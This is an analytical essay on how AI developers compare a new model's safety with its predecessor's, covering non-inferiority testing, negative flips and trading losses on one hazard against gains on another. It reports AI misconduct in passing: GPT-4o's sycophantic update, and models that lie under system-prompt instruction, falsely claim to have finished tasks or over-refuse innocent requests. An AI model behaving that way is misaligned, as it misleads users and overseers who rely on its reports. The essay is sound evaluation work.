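In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a more cautious baseline. It gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were more capable than Sonnet 5 but much less capable than Mythos 5. This comparison is sound because safeguards that are adequate for a stronger model should also be adequate for a weaker one with similar access, as long as the weaker model is no easier to trick into misuse.

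Opus 5 likewise looks like a large step up from Opus 4.8 but no step up from Mythos 5, so a developer free to choose the comparator afterwards could reach either verdict. The safest practice would be to report, for every hazard, a comparison with the model users are replacing and another with the strongest model that has similar access and safeguards. Anthropic's cards contain much of the data for this, but readers have to put it together themselves.

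### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released another update to its strongest line of models on 9 November 2026. The system card includes an "alignment risk update", which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta". He tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains "low".

More broadly, he criticizes how Anthropic gets from the evidence to its ratings, calling these marginal assessments "a function of vibes". Anthropic collects a lot of data, finds that the new model is moderately more capable than the old one, and then decides whether this crosses a threshold. He thinks the decisions are mostly good, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell which result would have led to a different decision.

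The biology results illustrate this. Because the model was at the frontier, Anthropic included an exercise with human experts, which it had not done for Opus 5. Graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours available without it. However, no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what kind of higher number would have met that threshold. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability, though he thinks this update probably wasn't one.

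Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it moved away from tests fixed in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious. That is a fair reason not to rely on fixed tests alone. But before each release, the company could still state publicly which results would make it order a full reassessment, while remaining free to order one for other reasons.

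Mowshowitz disagrees outright with Anthropic's conclusion that the model does not cross the AI research threshold. He cites a METR estimate, published days before his review, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as dramatic acceleration.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic distinguishes between doubling the rate of progress and doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort need not produce twice the progress. In July it also clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. But this was the second time since February that it had revised how it defines the threshold. A delta assessment is easy to misread if the definition changes between releases,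 because "still below the threshold" can mean a different level of ability each time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI covers some updates in an addendum to an earlier model's system card, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the use of safety cases. An addendum explicitly relies on the earlier card, so the baseline is easy to identify, but the addendum is only as good as the parts of that card that still apply. A safety case can stand on its own if it is based on evidence about the new model, but it is still a delta assessment if it instead reuses the conclusion about the earlier model.

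Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro can be extended to successor models for only four months, while Anthropic's duty to analyse a new public model depends on how much more capable it is. Neither rule is enough alone, but a developer could combine them by letting an old conclusion lapse after a fixed time, or earlier if tests show a marked change in capability or behaviour.

Of the three, Anthropic links individual releases most explicitly to a periodic assessment of all its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic's assessments look flawed here partly because outsiders can read and criticise its reasoning, whereas a weak comparison can go unnoticed in a shorter document that doesn't describe it.

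Williams and Freund also point out that the arrangement still relies largely on self-reporting. Anthropic decides what to redact, and its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. These rules don't require an outsider to check the comparison in an ordinary system card before the model goes on sale.

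## Testing whether a new model is no worse

Many comparative safety arguments depend on showing that two models are comparable, as Anthropic found for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in handling harmful requests. Lee and colleagues point out that inferring safety from a comparison replaces deduction with statistical inference, so the statistics have to be right. The standard method is a non-inferiority test, in which the developer states in advance how much worse the new model may be, then collects enough data to rule out a larger decline.

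### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer gives two models 500 harmful requests each. The baseline complies with 5 and the new model with 10. The observed failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, but an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, because chance alone could easily produce a gap this large. If the true rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, a test with 500 requests per model would miss it about three times in four.

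A significance test assumes that the models are equal and looks for evidence that they differ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that a non-significant result can mean either that the models are equal or that the test was too small to detect a difference. A developer who relies on such results therefore has an incentive to test less, because less testing makes it easier to report that nothing got worse.

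Very large tests have the opposite problem. With more than 11,000 paired trials, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes, even an effect far too small to matter will show up as significant. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how well models solve the same puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences for four models. All were below 5 percentage points, well inside the 10 points that the study had chosen to treat as equivalent. (Ten points would be absurdly generous for most safety tests.)

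### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Let $p_B$ and $p_N$ be the failure rates of the baseline and the new model, and let $\delta$ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the developer will still accept as "no worse". The null hypothesis, which the data have to overturn, is that the new model is worse by at least the margin:

$$H_0: p_N - p_B \ge \delta \qquad\qquad H_1: p_N - p_B < \delta$$

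The developer runs $n$ trials on each model, takes the difference between the observed failure rates $\hat p_N$ and $\hat p_B$, and adds an allowance for chance. This gives a 95% upper confidence bound:

$$U = \hat p_N - \hat p_B + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_N(1-\hat p_N)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n}}$$

The developer may claim non-inferiority only if $U$ is below the margin $\delta$. If the baseline fails 5 of 500 trials and the new model fails 10 of 500, $U$ is about 2.3 percentage points. The new model could plausibly have more than three times the baseline's failure rate, so the test doesn't support a "no worse" claim for any sensible margin.

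How many trials would be enough? If both models have the same true failure rate $p$, the number needed per model is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of passing a model that is truly equal. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% one-sided error and 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.842. With a failure rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points,

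$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.002^2} \approx 30{,}600$$

The table shows some possible results with 30,600 trials per model, if the baseline fails 306 times.

| Failures of the new model | Difference (points) | Upper bound (points) | Significantly worse? | Shown to be no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 306 | 0.00 | 0.13 | No | Yes |
| 318 | 0.04 | 0.17 | No | Yes |
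| 330 | 0.08 | 0.21 | No | No |
| 370 | 0.21 | 0.35 | Yes | No |

A result of 330 failures shows neither that the model is worse nor that it is no worse. The model would pass a significance test but fail a non-inferiority test.

Halving the margin to 0.1 points quadruples the requirement to about 122,000 trials per model, because the formula divides by the margin squared. The engineering guide recommends checking a stricter two-sided 95% interval, which would need about 38,900 trials instead of 30,600. The 80% power also assumes that the models are truly equal. A model that is really 0.1 points worse would pass the original test about one time in three, and such losses add up when the same margin is used release after release.

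These numbers assume independent trials, but developers often write a few hundred scenarios and generate many variants of each. If the 30,600 trials were 50 variants of each of 612 scenarios, and results within a scenario had a correlation of only 0.1, the trials would provide about as much information as 5,200 independent ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test that accounts for this clustering.

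A developer can apply the same test to the claim that the context has not changed. *Suitability Filter* (2025) does this for a single model by testing whether the model's estimated accuracy is more than a set margin lower on users' data than on the original test data.

### Choosing the margin

Setting the margin means judging how much additional harm is acceptable, which can't be calculated from a formula. If a chatbot receives ten million risky requests a day, even a margin of 0.2 percentage points permits 20,000 additional failures a day. Against a baseline failure rate of 1%, that is a fifth more failures.

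*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy and recommends a smaller one when a wrong action is much worse than a review. For a harm with a baseline rate of 1%, a 2-point margin would allow the rate to almost triple.

The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise it can choose one that the model happens to meet. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, calls its equivalence test exploratory because a reviewer suggested the 7-point margin after the researchers had inspected the main results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one its data support. AI developers could do the same by giving the upper bound for each hazard in the system card, so that readers could apply their own margins.

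The test could also reconcile the EU Code of Practice's "negligible" margin of error with its "sufficiently wide" safety margin. A developer could set $\delta$ at a negligible increase in risk and use the confidence bound as the safety margin for measurement error. A poorly measured model would then have to score clearly better than the reference model to qualify.

### Harms too rare to count

For the worst harms, a developer will usually see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

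$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

30,600 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

Two perfect scores are also very weak evidence that two models are equally safe. The baseline might fail once in ten million trials and the new model once in 10,000, a thousand times as often. The new model would still have a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure.

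Engineers of conventional software know this limit well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. Assuming that trials are independent can make the bound look better than it is. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) account for the assessor's doubts about independence when deriving cautious bounds for failure-free tests.

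A developer can learn more from the same number of trials by making them harder. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes a test environment in which the situations most likely to cause failures come up more often than in real use. If nothing else differs, the failure rate in the test can't be lower than the rate in use. Suppose that only 1% of ordinary requests could lead a chatbot to reveal private data, and the developer tests only requests of that kind. Then 30,000 trials without a failure show a rate below 1 in 10,000 for those requests, and below 1 in a million for ordinary use.

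But the developer has to know which requests belong to the dangerous 1%. The calculation is also no help against attackers, who don't send a random sample of requests.

### Running both models on the same prompts

A developer can save a great deal of testing by giving both models the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, and with separate sets one model may be unlucky in its draw. With shared prompts, only those on which the models differ contribute to the difference. Suppose 9,300 prompts give these results:

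| | New model safe | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safe | 9,179 | 28 |
| Baseline fails | 28 | 65 |

Each model fails on 93 prompts, or 1%, and 65 of these are the same for both. Exactly one model fails on 56 prompts, or 0.6% of the total. In the sample-size formula, this share replaces $2p(1-p)$, which was 1.98%, so about 9,300 prompts give the same upper bound on the difference, 0.13 percentage points, as 30,600 did without pairing. If the models' failures were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed.

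The usual significance test for two models' results on the same items is McNemar's test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses. It uses only the prompts on which the models differ and checks whether they split more unevenly between the models than chance would produce. Because this tests for a difference, the developer still needs the confidence bound on the paired difference to show non-inferiority.

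Reusing prompts can also make the new model look better than it is. If developers train it on prompts that the baseline failed, or on close copies, it will do better on those prompts than on fresh ones. A test made up entirely of prompts that the baseline failed is biased even without such training. The baseline failed them partly by chance, so an equally good model would look like an improvement.

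### New failures behind equal averages

In the table above, the two models have the same failure rate, but the new one fails on 28 prompts that the baseline handled safely. Machine-learning researchers call these cases negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied them in image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They trained the same type of network twice on the same images, changing only its random starting values. Both networks reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those disagreements are new errors, replacing one network with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the test images without changing overall accuracy.

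Negative flips occur in language models too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but the new version got 277 of the 951 questions the old one had answered correctly wrong, or 29%. The rate was much lower on work the models had mastered. Qwen 2.5 answered 1,196 school mathematics questions correctly, and its replacement, Qwen 3, got 31 of them wrong, or 2.6%.

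Some of these flips are noise, because each model answered each question only once and may answer differently on another attempt. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked every question ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with reliable improvement on 15.3% of the 2,000 questions and reliable deterioration on 12.7%. Qwen 3 was better at economics, physics and psychology and worse at law. The threshold for "reliable" was low enough that chance could produce some of the smaller changes. But among the questions that changed, the median shift was nine answers in ten, so most of the changes must be real.

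For the Llama pair, Cacioli also found that a single run would have missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the result reliably changed, and that 83 of the 329 flips it showed were noise. Running each prompt a few times is therefore worth the extra compute. He estimates that three runs were enough for good reliability on this test.

These models are small, and the tests concern knowledge, not safety. The evidence on safety is mixed. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour was more stable within model families than between them. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the rate of compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12%. But the rate could remain stable even if each model complied with different requests.

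*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate fell in five lines and rose in four. With only 40 scenarios, one extra violation raises the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of a real difference.

A new model can have negative flips and still be "no worse" if it fails as often as the old one on the same hazard and its failures are equally serious. But an average counts every failure equally. The 28 new failures might all involve users in a mental health crisis, while the 28 repaired ones were mild insults. Customers may also have built their own checks around the old model's known weaknesses, and those checks won't catch new weaknesses.

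*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, found a weakness of this kind. When a program had to search for text, the newest flagship models of three families replaced a plain search with one that interprets a pattern supplied by the caller. An attacker can supply a pattern that takes so long to process that the program hangs.

Someone can read all 28 transcripts in an afternoon, and this is probably the best use of time in the comparison. Developers can also reduce flips in training. Yan and colleagues trained a new image network to stay close to the old one's outputs, especially where the old one had been right. This cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images with almost no loss of accuracy. Sending risky requests back to the old model seems less promising. Sheng and Lu sent back a tenth of the requests in three cases, and accuracy clearly improved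 in only one.

### When fifty metrics must all be no worse

A large system card has dozens of safety metrics. Suppose a developer requires a new model to pass a non-inferiority test on each of fifty metrics, and each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, a model that is equal to its predecessor on every metric passes them all with probability $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs a power of about 99.6%. With the earlier failure rate and margin, that requires about 90,000 trials per model for each metric, or 4.5 million per model across all fifty.

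The strict rule has one advantage: it needs no correction for multiple testing. If the model is worse by the margin on even one metric, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all fifty.

Developers could instead test each metric for a significant decline. With fifty independent tests at the 5% level, an equally safe model has a 92% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This removes most of the false alarms but also makes real declines harder to detect, so a developer who adds metrics and corrects for them becomes less likely to notice a decline in any one of them.

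A correction for multiple testing is appropriate when a developer wants to claim non-inferiority separately for each metric that passes. If fifty metrics were all worse by exactly the margin, two or three would pass by luck at the 5% level. *PRISM* allows for this by testing each of its five equivalence claims at the 1% level. Retesting also makes a false pass more likely. A developer who runs a 5% test up to ten times, stopping at the first pass, has a 40% chance of passing a model that is worse by the margin.

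A workable compromise is to name a few serious hazards beforehand, set an acceptable margin of decline and a large enough test for each, and treat declines on other metrics as reasons to investigate. A new model will usually be slightly worse on some metric. Anthropic found that Opus 5 invents facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. A rule that allowed no decline would have stopped the release for that reason alone.

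Even for a single hazard, the choice of metric can determine whether a new model appears worse than its predecessor. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* measured the gap between code that works and code that is also secure, using either 1 or 50 attempts per task. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap widened for the middle versions with 50 attempts but not with one. The one-attempt result is relevant to a user who accepts the first answer, and the 50-attempt result to an attacker who can keep trying and may need only one success.

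### When the tests themselves change

All of this assumes the developer measures both models the same way. But developers often drop a test once models score near 100% on it, or replace it with a harder one. For Opus 5, Anthropic added two cybersecurity benchmarks and a new set of election conversations, and updated its test of influence campaigns.

New tests are welcome, but a new model's score on one can't be compared with the baseline's score on the old test, so the developer has to run the baseline on the new test as well. Anthropic evidently did this for the election conversations, since it reports that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. A cheap version of a saturated safety test is also worth keeping. A test that every model passes can still reveal a sudden decline, and without it the developer might have no measurement of that hazard.

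Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 using an index that combines many benchmarks. Adding or removing a benchmark and refitting such an index can change the old model's score as well as the new one's, so both scores have to come from the same fit.

A change of grader is easier to overlook. Most large tests now use another AI model to decide whether an answer was harmful. Suppose the old grader caught 90% of failures and its cheaper replacement catches 70%. If the baseline's true failure rate was 1.0%, its published rate is 0.90%. A new model with a true rate of 1.2% scores 0.84% with the new grader, so it looks safer than the baseline even though it fails 20% more often. The developer can prevent this by saving the baseline's answers and regrading them whenever the grader changes.

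### How much the old system's record can count

A baseline's long record of working well should count as evidence when a developer assesses its successor. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much it should count in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They were considering software such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, and cite the French railway rule as an example of the informal reasoning they wanted to make exact.

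Their measure is the probability that a system fails on demand, meaning when it has to act. The assessor states two beliefs. The first concerns the old system, for example 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The second is a degree of confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues then consider every probability distribution consistent with these beliefs and take the one that is worst for the new system. Before any tests, the expected failure probability in the worst case is

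$$1-(c-\alpha)(1-p_A)$$

where $p_A$ is the bound on the old system (0.001) and $\alpha$ is the doubt about that bound (0.01). The formula assumes $c$ is greater than $\alpha$. The table adds the effect of testing the new system without a single failure.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
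| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Without tests, 90% confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one provides little assurance, because in the worst case the other 10% is the chance that the new system fails every time. A modest number of tests without failures brings the estimated failure rate down to the old system's level. Further tests barely lower it, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is probably no worse. Both claims would hold if each system failed exactly once in 1,000 demands, so they provide no basis for a lower estimate, even after more tests without failures.

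An assessor who can give a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate can get below this floor, but the old record may still not reduce the testing needed. In one example with 90% confidence, the cautious method needs 100,000 failure-free tests to support a failure probability of about 1 in 8,800. A classical calculation that ignores the old system needs about 40,000 to support the same figure at 99% confidence. In a similar example with complete confidence, the old record does help, and 100,000 tests provide as much support as 175,000 would without it.

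Littlewood and colleagues also warn that even if an assessor is certain the new system is no worse, using the old system's distribution as the starting point for the new one looks cautious but can make the expected failure rate too low. In their example, updating that distribution with 100,000 clean tests gives an expected failure rate of about 9 per million, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 per million. Clean tests lower the expected failure rate mainly by ruling out very bad systems. But the new system might be better than the old one only if the old one was very bad, and then only enough to be mediocre. A mediocre system takes many more tests to rule out.

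Salako and colleagues suggest basing the confidence $c$ partly on how often similar changes have made things worse in the past. Adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system justifies high confidence, because the new system should fail only where both the old system and the monitor fail. Similar reasoning applies to a new filter around an unchanged AI model, but not to a new model. If misconduct rose in four of nine successors, as in the agent benchmark, a developer would start with a confidence of little more than one half. The developer could raise that figure with comparative tests, but must not then count the same tests again as the new model's clean record.

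The result applies only partly to chatbots. It assumes that the new system never fails in testing, but chatbots fail at a measurable rate on many hazards. It also assumes that test demands resemble real ones, but chatbots face people who look for their weak points. The result suits rare accidents better than misuse.

### An update that passed its comparisons

A developer can do all this correctly and still miss a problem that none of its tests measured. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew because the model had become sycophantic (too eager to please).

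The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because of the positive signals from users.

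A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because people tend to like flattery. The test OpenAI ran also included thumbs-up ratings, so it partly rewarded the new model for what its training had encouraged. A non-inferiority test on the same measure would have had the same flaw, whatever its margin.

Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version.

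Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to offer some new versions to volunteers first and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

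The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it returns. Acting on qualitative evidence, as OpenAI has promised to do, could also catch faults that nobody has written a test for yet, provided that OpenAI keeps its promise even when the numbers look good and a tester can say only that the model seems a bit off.

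## Whether a gain on one hazard may pay for a loss on another

A new model is rarely better than its predecessor on every hazard. After measuring the changes, the developer has to decide whether gains on some hazards can make up for losses on others.

### Two standards

Under global equivalence, the total risk must be no higher, though some hazards may have become worse. If $R_h(M)$ is the risk from hazard $h$ when people use model $M$, and $w_h$ is the weight given to that hazard, the new model $N$ passes against the baseline $B$ if

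$$\sum_h w_h R_h(N) \le \sum_h w_h R_h(B)$$

Per-hazard non-regression requires that no single hazard has become worse:

$$R_h(N) \le R_h(B) \quad \text{for every } h$$

Suppose a chatbot has only two hazards, bad medical advice and help for stalkers. An update cuts the expected harm of bad medical advice from 10 units a year to 6, but raises the expected harm of helping stalkers from 2 to 5. With equal weights, the total falls from 12 to 11, so the update passes the global test. It fails the per-hazard test because the harm from stalking is now 2.5 times as high.

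The global result depends heavily on the weights. If a unit of harm from stalking counts $w$ times as much as a unit from medical advice, the update passes only if $6 + 5w \le 10 + 2w$, or $w \le 4/3$. The update therefore passes with equal weights, but someone who sets $w$ at 1.5 would reject it.

A model that passes the per-hazard test also passes the global test under any set of non-negative weights. A model that passes the global test under every such set must also pass the per-hazard test, because for each hazard, one of those sets puts all the weight on it. The per-hazard test is therefore the standard to use when people can't agree on any weights at all.

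The per-hazard test also lets a developer conclude that the new model is within the acceptable limit on every hazard, provided the old model was. A lower total does not guarantee this. If the most harm from stalking that anyone should accept is 4 units, a rise from 2 to 5 makes the new model unacceptable even though its total is lower. A developer who relies on the total has to check each worsened hazard against its own limit, or argue that only the total matters.

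Even the per-hazard test permits some offsetting, because somebody has to decide what counts as one hazard. If "bad medical advice" is one hazard, an improvement in dosing advice can hide a decline in recognizing heart attacks. Treating all misuse as a single hazard is close to adopting the global standard. But if a developer divides hazards finely enough, they will nearly always find one that got worse.

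### What "globally" means in GAME

Despite its name, the French railway rule GAME ("globalement au moins équivalent", or "globally at least equivalent") allows much less offsetting than a comparison of total risk would. STRMTG distinguishes collective accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, from individual ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. An applicant may not use gains on individual risks to offset a shortfall on a collective risk. STRMTG gives as its reasons that collective accidents are severe and that the public is averse to them.

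The guide has no matching ban in the other direction. Under its wording, an applicant could try to argue that a metro's fewer derailments make up for slightly more people being hit at platforms, but the applicant would still have to convince the state's inspectors.

STRMTG lets applicants compensate for a structural shortfall, provided they justify it. They can improve another part of the system or add an operational measure, such as a special maintenance rule. For example, a tram with a longer braking distance might get a lower speed limit. This is quite different from trading medical advice against stalking, because the speed limit makes up for the weaker brakes and the tram should hit no more people than before. The guide doesn't expressly confine compensation to the same type of accident, but where an applicant's measures fall short, the applicant must use the compensating measures to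 demonstrate safety for each potential accident.

In its 2011 edition, STRMTG required applicants to demonstrate equivalence one type of accident at a time. Where safety fell short on some types, applicants could make "arbitrages" (trade-offs) across a group of them, within the limits on collective accidents. The 2022 edition dropped the sentence allowing these trade-offs. In both editions, STRMTG rejects a purely quantitative demonstration for a whole transport system because the system is too complex and depends on too many factors. An applicant therefore can't establish equivalence just by showing that a total has gone down.

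STRMTG's main guide for automated road vehicles does not repeat the distinction between collective and individual accidents, but companies must still demonstrate safety hazard by hazard. If they compare the vehicle with a reference system, they must also show that their measures prevent any loss of safety from each difference between the two. "Globally" in GAME thus mostly means that the applicant has to look at the whole system, including how its parts work together. It gives little support to an AI developer who wants to add up risks and report the total.

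### The case for offsetting

A developer that refuses every trade between hazards may keep a worse model in use. In the example, keeping the old chatbot causes one more unit of harm per year than switching to the new one. Some gains also bring losses. A model that answers more questions about medicines will help more patients, but it will occasionally help a poisoner too. Unlike the false alarms from running many tests, these losses are real, and more testing won't remove them.

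However, the developer usually has more options than releasing the update as it is or keeping the old model forever. Suppose it could repair the stalking problem in three months, which would bring that harm back to 2 units and the total down to 8. If it holds the release until then, the harm over the first year is

$$12 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 8 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 9$$

If it releases now and finishes the repair after a fraction $t$ of the year, the harm is $11t + 8(1-t)$, or $8 + 3t$. Releasing now is slightly better if the repair still takes three months (8.75 units). At four months, releasing now and waiting are equally harmful, and beyond that it would have been better to wait. A repair can easily take an extra month once the model is on sale and the team has moved on to the next one. The case for offsetting is much stronger when nobody knows how to repair the loss, or when repairing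 it would destroy the gain.

### The case against

In the example, users who ask about their health gain, and victims of stalking, who may never have used the chatbot, lose. The users can stop asking if they decide the risks of medical advice outweigh its benefits. The victims have no such choice, and a smaller total does little to justify their loss.

The weights are another problem. The developer has to set them before seeing the results, as with a non-inferiority margin. It also has to say how many cases of fraud are as bad as one case of stalking, and there is no reason to expect other people to agree with its answer.

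Adding up expected deaths can also hide a larger risk of catastrophe. Suppose an update cuts deaths from bad medical advice from 10 a year to 6, but raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Expected deaths from such attacks rise from 1 a year to 4, so the total falls from 11 to 10. The update passes the global test although the attack has become four times as likely. In almost every year no attack would occur, and the records would show only the fall in deaths from bad advice.

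The developer might be able to measure the medical part of this sum reasonably well, but its estimates for the attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If both attack estimates are ten times too low, the total rises from 20 to 46.

Someone who favors adding up deaths across hazards could answer that a death in an attack is no worse than a death from bad advice, and that public aversion to large disasters is a poor reason to let more people die in small ones. The point about aversion seems right, but a large attack can also overwhelm hospitals and cause harm that the same number of separate deaths would not, and the developer can't undo it by withdrawing the model.

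### Positive risk balance and automated cars

In a similar debate about automated cars, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded in 2017 that approval of automated driving systems requires, as a minimum, a "positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human drivers cause. Engineers now usually call this a positive risk balance. The same rule in the commission's report puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations.

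Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a positive risk balance is not sufficient. One of his concerns is that risk can shift onto vulnerable people even when the average improves. For instance, if human drivers in a city killed 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 45 pedestrians, total deaths would fall by 15. But 15 more pedestrians would die each year, and pedestrians gain nothing from the occupants' added safety.

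Koopman also objects that a good average does not excuse negligent driving. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't use twenty years without an accident as a defense. And nobody can establish before release whether self-driving cars will cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because human drivers in the United States kill someone only about once per 100 million miles.

The usual reply is that waiting leads to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled the introduction of automated cars in the United States. In every scenario, releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives over the long term than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Defenders of a positive risk balance can add that human drivers don't distribute risk fairly either. A ban on any shift in risk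 would preserve the baseline's distribution, however unfair, including the risk that drunk drivers now pose to pedestrians.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection or forbids all shifts in risk, but a weaker reply to the objection about negligence. If a car regularly fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, the company can repair that fault without giving up the lives the car saves elsewhere, so the good average is no reason to leave the fault alone. For language models as well as cars, it matters whether the gain requires the loss or the loss is a separate defect.

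### Mixed results for Claude Fable 5.1

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example of a mixed result. Anthropic tested the model through the API, which other companies use to build it into their products, and on its own website, claude.ai. Only the website tests used a system prompt, which contained safety instructions, and neither set of tests included the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. The table gives failure rates, so lower is better.

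| Failure | Where | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a single harmful request | API | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| | claude.ai | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Refusal of an innocent request on a sensitive subject | API | 0.01% | 0% |
| | claude.ai | 0.59% | 0.34% |
| Inappropriate behaviour in a long conversation about biological weapons | API | 6% | 27% |
| | claude.ai | 8% | 11% |
| Inappropriate behaviour in a long conversation about tracking and surveillance | API | 4% | 27% |

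The model was also Anthropic's most robust so far on an external test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more likely than recent models to lie when a system prompt instructed it to and the harm seemed low. On an automated test of overall misaligned behaviour, it did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5.

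These results can't simply be added up. Anthropic grades long conversations with a different rubric for each risk area and warns against comparing scores between areas. Even for single requests, the total would depend on the mix of harmful and innocent requests the model receives. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave about 2.3 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests than Fable 5, and about one fewer refusal per 10,000 innocent requests on sensitive subjects. The extra harmful answers would equal the avoided refusals in number only if the model received about 230 of these innocent requests for every harmful one, and even then a harmful answer and a mistaken refusal would not matter equally.

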